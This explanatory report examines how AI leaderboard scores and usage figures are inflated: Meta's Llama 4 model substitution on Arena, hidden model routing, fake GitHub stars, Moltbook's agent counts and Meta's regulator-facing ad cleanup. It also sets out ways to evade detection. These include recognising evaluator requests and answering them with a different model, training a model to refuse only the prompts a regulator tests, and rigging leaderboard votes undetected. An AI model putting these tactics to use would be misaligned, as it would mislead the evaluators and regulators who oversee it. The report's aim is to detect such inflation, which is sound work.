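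Arena's position is better than a credit rating agency's in one respect, because providers don't pay for their rank and Arena also lists models from companies that buy nothing. But its errors are harder to detect. A default eventually exposes a bad credit rating, while no comparable event would reveal that a model's score was 5 points too high. American rules now bar rating agencies' sales staff from taking part in ratings, but Arena's announcement of its paid service doesn't describe any such separation.

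When LMArena became a company, it argued that staying neutral was essential to its business. That incentive probably deters crude manipulation such as altering votes, but it is a weaker protection when the company is choosing between several defensible rules and one of them benefits a large customer.

### What Arena had changed by late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025. By October 2026, Arena had fully adopted one of them in its published policy and partly adopted another.

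| Recommendation | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Providers receive these results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Providers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. The policy gives examples of reasons for retirement but sets no shares. |
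| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly adopted. Sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments. |
| List all retired models publicly | Adopted. Arena promised a list from June 2025 and still maintains one. |

Arena's policy has become less specific about sampling. The April 2026 version listed extra appearances for new and leading models as an example of Arena's adjustments. The October version omits the example and mentions only "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

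Arena has also made useful changes beyond the five recommendations, including the reweighting, the "preliminary" label and the public log of changes to its methods. It has released its leaderboard history as a dataset, so anyone can check how scores and ranks moved after a rule change.

That history doesn't include the individual votes needed to recalculate the scores. In 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from 1 July of that year, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the rankings. By April 2026, LMArena offered only "a fraction" of the data in its policy, but still said that anyone could audit the leaderboard. Outsiders therefore can't check LMArena's decisions about which votes to leave out.

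## Submitting one model and releasing another

Even if Arena published every vote, outsiders could not tell whether the model that earned the votes is the one they can use. A provider can have one model measured and then release or serve another under the same name. This tactic, called substitution, requires neither luck nor dishonest voters. The score may be accurate for the model voters judged, but readers apply it to a different one. Fresh votes remove the luck from selective publication, but they don't fix substitution, because they only make the score of the submitted model more precise.

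### Llama 4

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's press release highlighted Maverick's LMArena score of 1417, which placed the model second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta got that score with a model that people could not download. Researchers reading Meta's documentation noticed that it had entered an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release. Choosing the best of them would have been less misleading if Meta had then released that one.

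Meta partly disclosed the difference. The entry's full name on the site ended in "Experimental", and a Meta executive's announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score of 1417 to an experimental chat version. But in the same sentence, the executive used that score to support a claim about Maverick's performance for its cost, even though the Maverick available to customers at that cost did not perform that well.

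Even expert readers missed the disclosure. Willison told The Verge that the second-place ranking had really impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. The score was worthless to a programmer who could not use the model that earned it.

LMArena responded two days after the release. It said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy the way it expects providers to, and that Meta should have stated more plainly that it had customised this model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and promised to update its policies.

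In those battles, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena's style control setting estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and corrects the scores for it. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain only part of its success. The rest could come from better content or from something the correction misses, such as a friendly tone.

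The released version ranked much lower, in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder, which published a screenshot of the table. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above widely used Claude models. A fall of 30 places therefore exaggerates the difference in quality, but the higher rank still mattered for publicity, since Meta probably wouldn't have mentioned 32nd place in a press release.

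The released Maverick looked better on other tests. Artificial Analysis initially gave it 49 points on an index of seven standardised tests, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Arena's ranking misled people mainly about how much users liked Maverick's answers, and less about its general ability.

### The rule Arena added

The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. But a few weeks later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. By that standard, LMArena should not have listed the experimental Maverick and shares responsibility for doing so. It may have assumed that Meta was about to release the same model.

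LMArena's policy from mid-2025 did not yet include the promised rule that the tested and released models must match. By 30 April 2026, Arena required any provider that wanted a score before releasing its model publicly to confirm in writing that the two versions would be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can evaluate the public version.

The policy doesn't explain how Arena would find a difference between the submitted and released models, so the rule depends heavily on the provider's honesty. A false written statement would at least be harder to excuse than a vague footnote.

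Two copies of a model can also behave differently if they receive different instructions. Arena's April 2026 policy let the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question. A provider could have used this to make its model chattier on Arena than for customers. By October, Arena had removed the sentence that allowed providers to choose the prompt, but it had not added a ban.

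### Training on the test is a different charge

Soon after the release, a rumour spread that Meta had also trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Such training gives a model a score it doesn't deserve. When a company instead submits one model and releases another, the tested model may deserve its score, but the public gets a different model.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's vice-president of generative AI, called the rumour "simply not true" and said Meta would never do that. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to services that had not finished setting up the models. Al-Dahle was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in denying it. The evidence about the experimental version doesn't settle the matter, because Meta could have tuned a model for conversation without training it on any test.

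In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him more fully, as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His claim goes further than Meta's 2025 acknowledgement, which concerned a single leaderboard.

Mixing models in this way can produce a set of scores that no single model has achieved. Suppose one version gets 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, and another gets 60% and 80%. A company that reports the better result on each test will publish 80% for both, although neither version scored 80% on both.

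LeCun's remark is important because he was a senior figure at Meta, but he did not lead the Llama 4 team. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that he had recently claimed to have had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company, after disagreeing with Meta's direction. The published quotations don't identify the benchmarks or versions involved. They support the charge that Meta used several variants, but not the charge that it trained on the test.

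*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical overview of the models, relies mainly on the results Meta published for the released versions. This avoids the mismatch on Arena, but readers still have to trust Meta's figures, though with an open-weight model they can rerun the tests themselves.

### Several models behind one name

Some services use routing, in which software sends each request to one of several models. The customer may see only one name. When several models answer under one name, it is unclear what a score for that name should measure.

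Evaluators had to decide this in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's software screened every prompt for risky subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Developers who connected their own programs to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, unless they had switched on the same fallback.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and ranked it first in its Intelligence Index. It scored 64.9, about 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of the tasks. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published one set of results that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the two:

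| Vals AI test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The case for the combined score is that it reflects what customers get. Someone who asks a biology question in Anthropic's app may get an answer from Opus 4.8, so a score for Fable 5 without the screening would measure a product the public can't use.

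The objection is that readers will credit Fable 5 with another model's work. Opus 4.8 handled 8% of the tasks. If it got 60% of those right, it contributed about 5 points to the index, roughly Fable 5's whole lead over GPT-5.5. This is a rough estimate because the index combines tests with different scoring methods. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can adjust the screening at any time, which would change the mix of models and make the published score out of date.

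Either method is defensible if the evaluator labels the result clearly. Artificial Analysis named the fallback model and reported how often it was used, so its score was not inflated. A reader who saw only "Claude Fable 5" in first place could still overestimate how much of the result came from that model. This hardly matters to a buyer choosing an app, but it matters a great deal to a laboratory that wants to use Fable 5 for biology and has not switched on the fallback.

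Routing is a bigger problem when evaluators can easily miss it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, checked the logs and reported the results separately. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the screening had brought in Opus 4.8. An evaluator who overlooked the log would have unknowingly published a misleading score for Fable 5. In this test the mixture lowered the score, so hidden routing doesn't always inflate a result.

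Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch, but Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it first on 16 June, four points above Opus 4.8. As with the experimental Maverick, readers could not use the top-ranked model, but this time the evaluator noted that it was unavailable.

Changing a model's settings can affect its score as much as switching to another model. Providers often let customers choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, and higher effort takes more computing and costs more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 at maximum effort but only 58 at low effort, which used about an eleventh as many tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at maximum effort. A customer who chose Fable 5.1 because it ranked first and then ran it on the cheapest setting would get worse performance than the ranking suggested. Artificial Analysis lists the setting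 beside the score, and in July Arena added "Max" to the name of an entry for Kimi K3 to show which setting it used.

### Changing a model after it has a score

A provider can also release the model it tested and replace it later. Updates are routine, and many are improvements. In March 2025, for example, Willison noted that GPT-4o had received another update in ChatGPT. If the model's name doesn't change, readers can't tell whether an old score still applies.

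Old votes can protect a model's score long after a change for the worse. Suppose a model has 1500 points from 20,000 votes, and its provider replaces it with a cheaper version worth 1460. If Arena keeps counting all the votes together, the listed score after another 5,000 votes will be roughly

(20,000 × 1500 + 5,000 × 1460) / 25,000 = 1492

The score would still be 32 points too high. If the provider made the change to save money and told nobody, this would count as inflation, even though the original score was sound. If the replacement were better, the original score would be too low.

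Arena's policy offers little protection against this. A provider must keep its model available for at least 30 days after launch, but the policy doesn't require the model to stay the same. The mid-2025 version of the policy required third-party services to remain unchanged for as long as they were listed. Arena now lists only models from their original developers and has no equivalent rule for them.

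Arena sometimes separates versions by name. In March 2026 it added a date to the entry for an older version of xAI's image generator and gave the undated name to the current one. In December 2025 it renamed another xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, to "grok-4-fast-chat", a day after adding a separate reasoning version. The model had been on the text leaderboard for 11 weeks by then, and until the name changed, a reader could easily have applied its score to the reasoning version. The log contains no evidence that xAI intended this.

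No case since Llama 4 has comparable public evidence that a provider promoted one model with another's score. The closest parallel in Arena's log is five Amazon models with "experimental-chat" in their names, which Arena listed between October 2025 and March 2026. These entries are not evidence of substitution, because the names make clear what Arena tested and Arena's rules already required listed models to be publicly available.

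### Recognising the tester

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the method in September 2015.

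An AI provider could do much the same with less effort when Arena or another evaluator uses the provider's own service. The requests normally come from an account the provider can identify, so it could send them to a stronger model, or give the usual model more computing time, and serve everyone else as before. If the test questions are public, the provider could also recognize the test from them.

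This would mislead readers about how the product behaves for everyone except the tester. It would be more deceptive than what Meta did, because Meta's documentation at least mentioned the experimental version. Even an evaluator that insisted on testing the public service would get the wrong result. Anthropic's screening of Fable 5 is not an example of this, since it depended on the subject of the prompt and applied to customers as well as evaluators.

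No AI provider is publicly known to have recognised a ranking's requests and answered them with a different model. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light after researchers measured emissions from cars on the road. The equivalent check for AI is to send the ranking's questions from an account the provider has no reason to recognise, then test whether both sets of answers come from the same model.

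## Inflated usage and engagement figures

Usage figures are harder for outsiders to check than model scores, because outsiders can send a model questions but rarely see the logs that usage figures come from. The choice of which events to count can change the published number severalfold.

### From a log to a number

A log lists events, such as an account opening an app or a program requesting an answer. Each common unit of usage leaves the company some room to choose which events to count.

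| Unit | Choices that raise the figure |
|---|---|
| User | Counting accounts or devices instead of people, or counting everyone who opened the product instead of those who asked it something |
| Session | Starting a new session after ten minutes of inactivity instead of thirty |
| Download | Counting each file instead of each complete model, or counting repeat downloads by the same machine |
| Agent | Counting every registration instead of the agents that did something |
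| Token | Counting the text a model reads as well as the text it writes |

A company's token count depends heavily on whether it includes the tokens a model reads or only those it writes, because a chatbot normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose a user asks ten questions of 100 tokens each and gets ten answers of the same length. The model writes 1,000 tokens but reads 10,000 over the ten turns, so the company could report either 1,000 or 11,000 tokens for the same chat.

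A generous definition leaves the log accurate but includes things readers would not expect. Someone can instead manufacture activity by filling the log with events that reflect no real interest in the product. A company can also report only the period or group of customers that looks best. If a start-up earns $1 million a month from January to November and $3 million in December, its annual revenue run rate in December is $36 million, although it earned $14 million that year.

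An invented example shows how far definitions alone can stretch a user count. Suppose a chatbot's log for June contains 10 million accounts:

| What the account did in June | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot but sent nothing, often because someone pressed a button on a phone by accident | 5.0 million |
| Sent messages in one week and never came back | 2.4 million |
| Sent messages automatically, from a program | 1.0 million |
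| Sent messages every week, from a person | 1.6 million |

The company could announce 10 million monthly users by counting every account that opened the chatbot. Counting only accounts that sent a message gives 5 million. If some people have separate accounts for home and work, the 1.6 million accounts in the last row might belong to 1.2 million people who use the chatbot every week. The largest count is more than eight times the smallest. Each count is accurate if the company labels it properly, but announcing that "10 million people use our chatbot" would inflate the number of users.

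An auditor with the usage log could recount users under a stricter definition. Manufactured activity is harder to remove because the log records it the same way as real use.

### Bought stars on GitHub

Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Some programmers star each other's projects by arrangement, and some projects have offered gifts in return for stars. In the largest study of manufactured popularity in software, *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched for such stars among the 326 million that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024.

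Their software, StarScout, looks for two patterns in GitHub's public records:

- An account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same projects at about the same time. There must be at least ten such projects, and each must get stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

The researchers reasoned that a seller can hardly avoid showing at least one of the two patterns, because it must use either throwaway accounts or old ones, and old accounts have to act together to deliver the stars on time.

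Real people sometimes match these patterns. Sellers' accounts also seem to star popular projects as camouflage, so a few fake stars don't show that a project's owner bought any. StarScout therefore counted a project as having a campaign only if it got more than 50 fake stars in a single month, these made up more than half of that month's stars, and fake stars made up more than a tenth of the project's total.

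StarScout, a tool for detecting fake stars on GitHub, found about 6 million suspected fake stars. A stricter test reduced the count to 3.81 million, from about 301,000 accounts across 18,617 projects. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

He and colleagues could not check whether individual stars were fake, but two tests suggest that StarScout works fairly well. It found 81% of the projects in a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

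Most of the projects that disappeared probably spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, judging by their names. Of the 580 surviving projects that the researchers classified, 96 were AI projects, the largest category after spam and phishing. Many were start-up products or code for academic papers. AI projects also made up 25 of the 78 that reached GitHub's Trending page, which shows programmers what is currently popular.

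The study doesn't establish who paid for the stars. A founder, an employee acting alone or an outside promoter could have bought them, so insiders may have run only some of these campaigns. The researchers avoided naming projects unless they were obviously malicious, because even a method that was 99% accurate would wrongly accuse about 180 projects.

Buying stars helped projects attract real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. But two months may be enough for a start-up that is raising money, and the researchers cite reports that venture investors look at stars when they judge a product. Those investors would learn more from signs of actual use. The researchers found 738 published software packages linked to projects with star-buying campaigns, and about 70% of these packages had no other package depending on them.

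### Moltbook's agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and within days claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security company Wiz then found that the site had left its database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast users could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

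One outsider may have produced most of Moltbook's count of 1.5 million agents. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had told his own AI agent to register a million users (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Associated Press). If the count included all of them, the remaining owners had about 29 agents each.

Moltbook's operator still chose which number to show. Three days after Wiz published findings that showed how easily anyone could inflate the site's agent count, the site displayed a total of more than 1.6 million without a warning. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Wiz was lenient about the missing checks, which it attributed to how new such sites are. That explanation is reasonable for the first few days, but weaker for the decision to keep displaying the total without a warning after Wiz's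 findings came out.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers only the agents that wrote something during a 14-day period. The counts below come from different sources and slightly different dates, but they differ by far more than that could explain.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million |
| Agents that wrote a post or comment in 14 days | 55,932 |
| Human owners | about 17,000 |
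| Agents with at least five posts | 9,838 |
| Agents with at least five posts at regular intervals | 1,510 |

The last row is an attempt to count agents that acted on their own. Many agents on the site ran on software that woke them at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent that posted at irregular times probably had a person prompting it. By this test, 15% of the agents with at least five posts seemed autonomous, 55% seemed to have human help and the rest were unclear. The test is imperfect because technical faults can also make posts irregular. The number of comments was also a poor measure of activity, because four accounts working together wrote 32% of them.

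Some researchers relied on the registration count anyway. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of over two million registered agents that interact without human users. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), but it is unclear whether the number of agents influenced the purchase.

### Employees who compete to use AI

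In 2026, employees of several large technology companies inflated their AI use to look good at work. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude, which listed the 250 people who used the most tokens. Munis (2026) writes in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average for Meta's 85,000 employees.

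The leaderboard disappeared two days after the technology news site The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee had taken it down voluntarily, without a request from the company.

Amazon's version, KiroRank, scored employees on their use of the company's own AI coding platform. Some gave the AI trivial tasks to climb the ranking, according to a Financial Times report described in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Several admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after complaints from managers about not using AI enough.

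Amazon's explanations are hard to reconcile. It told staff it was closing the leaderboard, KiroRank, because it had achieved its goal of encouraging them to use AI. But a spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* said that employees had created KiroRank as a test and that it was never an approved tool. The spokesperson added that Amazon doesn't require teams to use AI or judge employees by how much they use it, though it monitors token use to understand costs. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it.

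People may inflate their usage even if they don't care about winning. A Microsoft engineer told *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter about the software industry, that they did it to avoid appearing to use too little AI. The engineer asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to develop.

These leaderboards were internal, so their scores were not public. The tokens can still affect public figures, because a pointless request uses a provider's chips just as a useful one does. Large technology companies tell investors that customers use their AI chips as fast as the companies can install them, Roytburg writes, and some of those customers are the companies' own staff.

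Pointless use can also raise a provider's revenue. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses for her estimates, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would cost $300 million, or about $3.6 billion a year at the same pace. That is about 5% of the combined annual revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was more than $70 billion in May. The comparison is rough because Meta may have paid a different price or used other models. Much of the work was also probably useful. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive.

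Neither provider would have done anything wrong by including such sales. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the two companies' revenue represents real economic activity. But that spending may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting their employees' use of AI.

### When a higher count brings legal duties

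The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Its heaviest duties can apply to services with 45 million or more, which can give companies a reason to understate their users. Companies count these users themselves. The law calls them "active recipients", and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the act and later guidance from the European Commission help to define the term.

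ChatGPT is now subject to these duties. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. It also designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. All three had declared that they were over the threshold. They have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

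OpenAI's count covers only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. According to Search Engine Land, the figure rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the report for the six months to March 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* put it at 120.4 million six months later, and it was 159.1 million by March 2026. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI warns readers not to use the number for any purpose other than those of the Act.

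OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users in the EU counts only people who use search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes them as only some of ChatGPT's EU audience, because many conversations never involve a web search. The legal category is search engines and the page labels the figure clearly, so counting only search isn't evidence of bad faith. But OpenAI has some control over the number because it designs the software that determines when ChatGPT searches the web.

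The 41.3 million reported for early 2025 could be honest, even though it was just under the threshold. When a service is growing fast, its six-month average can easily fall below its current number of users. If monthly users had risen steadily from 21 million in October to 61 million in March, the average would have been 41 million, even though the service had passed 45 million. OpenAI also reported nearly three times as many users in its next count, so understating the earlier one would have gained it little.

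ChatGPT's designation was delayed because the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot counted as a search engine, not because of the reported number. OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, and the Commission took ten months to decide. The extra duties begin more than a year after OpenAI first reported a number above the threshold.

Roblox was much closer to the threshold, with about 46.6 million reported users, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Removing 3.5% of them, perhaps by filtering out more suspected duplicate accounts, would have brought it below 45 million. Roblox still reported a number above the threshold, which is modest evidence that companies don't always act on this incentive.

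### Cleaning up what regulators search for

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a similar reason to make a number look small. Its Ad Library is a public, searchable database of the ads on its platforms. Japanese regulators used it as a simple test of how well Meta was dealing with fraudulent ads, some of which contained fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. A December 2025 Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), described Meta's response based on internal company documents.

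Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in its ad library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted apparently fraudulent ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. One document describes the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A later memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days.

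A leading Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. The documents don't prove that the searches caused that decision, but Meta considered the tactic successful enough to add to a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because it also removed them from Meta's platforms. He said staff regularly check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

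Stone is right that deleting a scam ad does some good, but it can improve regulators' search results far more than it reduces the total number of scam ads. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 scam ads, and 100 of them match the terms that regulators search for. Deleting those 100 removes all the scam ads regulators would find, but only 10% of the total. Regulators who took the searches as a fair sample would conclude that the problem was gone. If Meta used the tactic as the documents describe and didn't tell regulators, the tactic meets the definition of inflation for a figure where lower is better. The reported fall in user complaints would be better evidence of a real improvement, but Meta also produces that figure.

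The same method would work on an AI company's safety record. A company that knew which harmful requests a regulator tries could train its model to refuse those without training it to refuse similar ones.

### Usage as evidence of safety

Under the Digital Services Act, a large audience is a reason to examine a service more closely. OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security. Someone could also take a large audience as a sign of safety, reasoning that so many people would not use a dangerous product.

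Even an honest user count mainly measures how many people are exposed to a system. How many of them are harmed also depends on the risk to each user. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 receives seriously harmful advice in a month. ChatGPT's search feature would then have given such advice to about 410 people a month in the EU in early 2025, and to about 1,860 at its latest reported size. That number would have grown about four and a half times with no change in the risk to each user.

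Heavy use can be evidence of safety if someone reliably records what goes wrong. If a failure has not occurred in n independent uses, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 3 million uses without a failure, a rate above one in a million is unlikely. But if the company would notice only one failure in a hundred, the same record makes only rates above one in 10,000 unlikely.

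Many failures of AI systems are easy to miss. A person who follows bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad, and a fraudster who gets useful help has no reason to complain. Both might return the next day and raise the engagement figures. People may also use a chatbot often because it helps them or because they have become dependent on it. An overseer would need to know how often the system caused harm as well as how often people used it. But a company could lower the reported rate of harm by recording fewer complaints, as the police in Campbell's example did with unsolved crimes.

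## How outsiders can detect inflation

An outsider's chance of detecting inflation depends mainly on what data they can get. They can look for voters who behave oddly if they have the voting records, but with only a web browser they have to collect their own evidence. Every method produces some false alarms, and an insider who knows how it works can often evade it.

### With the voting records

Honest voters disagree with one another, but in fairly predictable proportions. If the scores imply that model A beats model B 70% of the time, about 70% of honest voters who see that pair should choose A. Huang and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, turn this into a test of a single voter:

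1. For each of the person's votes, find the probability that an honest voter would have made the same choice.
2. Multiply these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the whole record, and calculate T = −2 ln L. Unusual choices make T larger.
3. Simulate many honest voters and calculate T for each of them.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as large as the real person's. If it is below 0.01, flag the person.

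Suppose someone votes in 20 battles, each with a favourite that honest voters choose 70% of the time. An honest voter would typically back the favourite 14 times, for a T of 24.4. Someone who backed it only 8 times would have a T of 34.6. Only about 0.5% of honest voters would score that high, so the test would flag this person.

The test works well against a careless attacker who always votes for the target model and chooses at random in every other battle. It catches the attacker sooner when the models' scores are further apart. If favourites win 70% of the time, about 75 random votes give a 90% chance of catching the attacker. If they win only 58% of the time, as the first-ranked model did against the twentieth in March 2026, the same chance requires about 500 votes. The test has therefore become weaker as the leading models' scores have moved closer together.

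An attacker can escape detection by voting for the higher-ranked model in battles without the target, since that is also an honest voter's most likely choice. Someone who chose the higher-ranked model in all 20 battles would have a T of 14.3, the lowest possible. The attacker's votes for the target hardly affect the total, because the target appears in only one or two of every hundred battles.

Huang and colleagues suggest catching these copiers by showing users slightly wrong scores. The operator adds random noise to the published scores and keeps the true ones secret. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so their votes still follow the true scores, while a copier's votes follow the false ones. The operator then calculates

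Λ = P(these votes, if the person copied the altered scores) / P(these votes, if the person is honest)

and flags people with a high Λ. For a given rate of false alarms, no other test based on the same two probabilities catches more copiers. Suppose A truly leads B by 10 points, but the published table puts B ahead. Honest voters would choose B about 49% of the time, so fewer than one in 1,000 would choose it in ten battles out of ten. A copier would do so every time.

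In the simulations, adding more noise to the scores caught more attackers but moved models further from their true ranks. With four models within 2 points of one another, as in November's table, even a little noise would change their order. Publishing the votes would undermine the noise, since an attacker could use them to recalculate the true scores. An operator that wanted to favour a customer could also blame the secret noise for any score that outsiders failed to reproduce.

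Fleisig and colleagues propose looking for voters whose votes always help the same model, because an honest person's votes should sometimes hurt it. They also want arenas to stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. That would have exposed the attacker in Huang and colleagues' simulation, who voted in only about one in 66 battles. But Fleisig and colleagues concede that rigging is still hard to detect if a group shares the work or each person rigs only some of their votes.

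A provider with thousands of employees could do both. It could also have them ask questions that suit its model and then vote honestly, which none of these tests would catch. The operator can defeat the tests even more easily, since it holds the records and can remove votes before anyone else sees them. Arena has removed abnormal voters' votes since September 2025, but outsiders can't check whose votes it removed.

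Honest people can fail these tests too. Someone who writes only in Hungarian may sincerely prefer models that most voters rank low. A company could also come under suspicion for votes cast by an enthusiastic fan, or by a rival who rigged them clumsily to frame it.

### Why most flagged voters may be innocent

Even an accurate test will flag mostly honest people if cheating is rare. If an arena has 100,000 honest voters and 100 dishonest ones, a test that flags 1% of the honest voters and 90% of the dishonest ones will flag 1,000 honest voters and 90 dishonest ones.

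| | Honest | Dishonest | Share who are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Flagged once | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| Flagged again on new votes | 10 | 81 | 89% |

The test flags 1,090 people, of whom only 90 are guilty. Testing the flagged people again on new votes helps a lot, but the last row is too optimistic. It is calculated as if an honest person who fails once is no more likely than other honest people to fail again, and the Hungarian speaker would probably fail both times. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more cheats.

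How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the result. Ignoring the votes of all 1,090 people would discard about 1% of the honest votes, which a large arena can easily do without. The main drawback is that the ranking would lose some voters with minority tastes. Accusing any one of those people of cheating would be wrong 11 times out of 12. Accusing a company would also require evidence that the flagged voters worked for it.

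The total number of flagged voters can reveal a problem even if the operator can't tell who is responsible. If all 100,100 voters were honest, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,001 of them, typically give or take about 32. A total of 1,090 would therefore be suspicious, but only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate were 1.1%, honest voters alone would produce about 1,100 flags.

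### With only public access

Singh and colleagues had no access to Arena's full records, so they combined several incomplete sources. Each source filled a gap in the others.

| Source | Size | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past battles that Arena had published | About 2 million | How the questions changed over time |
| Battles that Arena had shared with Cohere about its own models | 43,729 | The same, with full conversations |
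| Saved versions of the leaderboard | 14,300 entries for 243 models | How many battles each model had, and when the number stopped rising |
| Battles that their own software took part in | 5,864 | Unreleased models and how often each model appeared |

Arena published its leaderboards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that keeps earlier versions of files, so the old leaderboards were still available. If a model's battle count stopped rising from one version to the next, Arena had probably stopped showing it. The researchers could compare these models with Arena's official list of retired models to find those that Arena had removed without notice.

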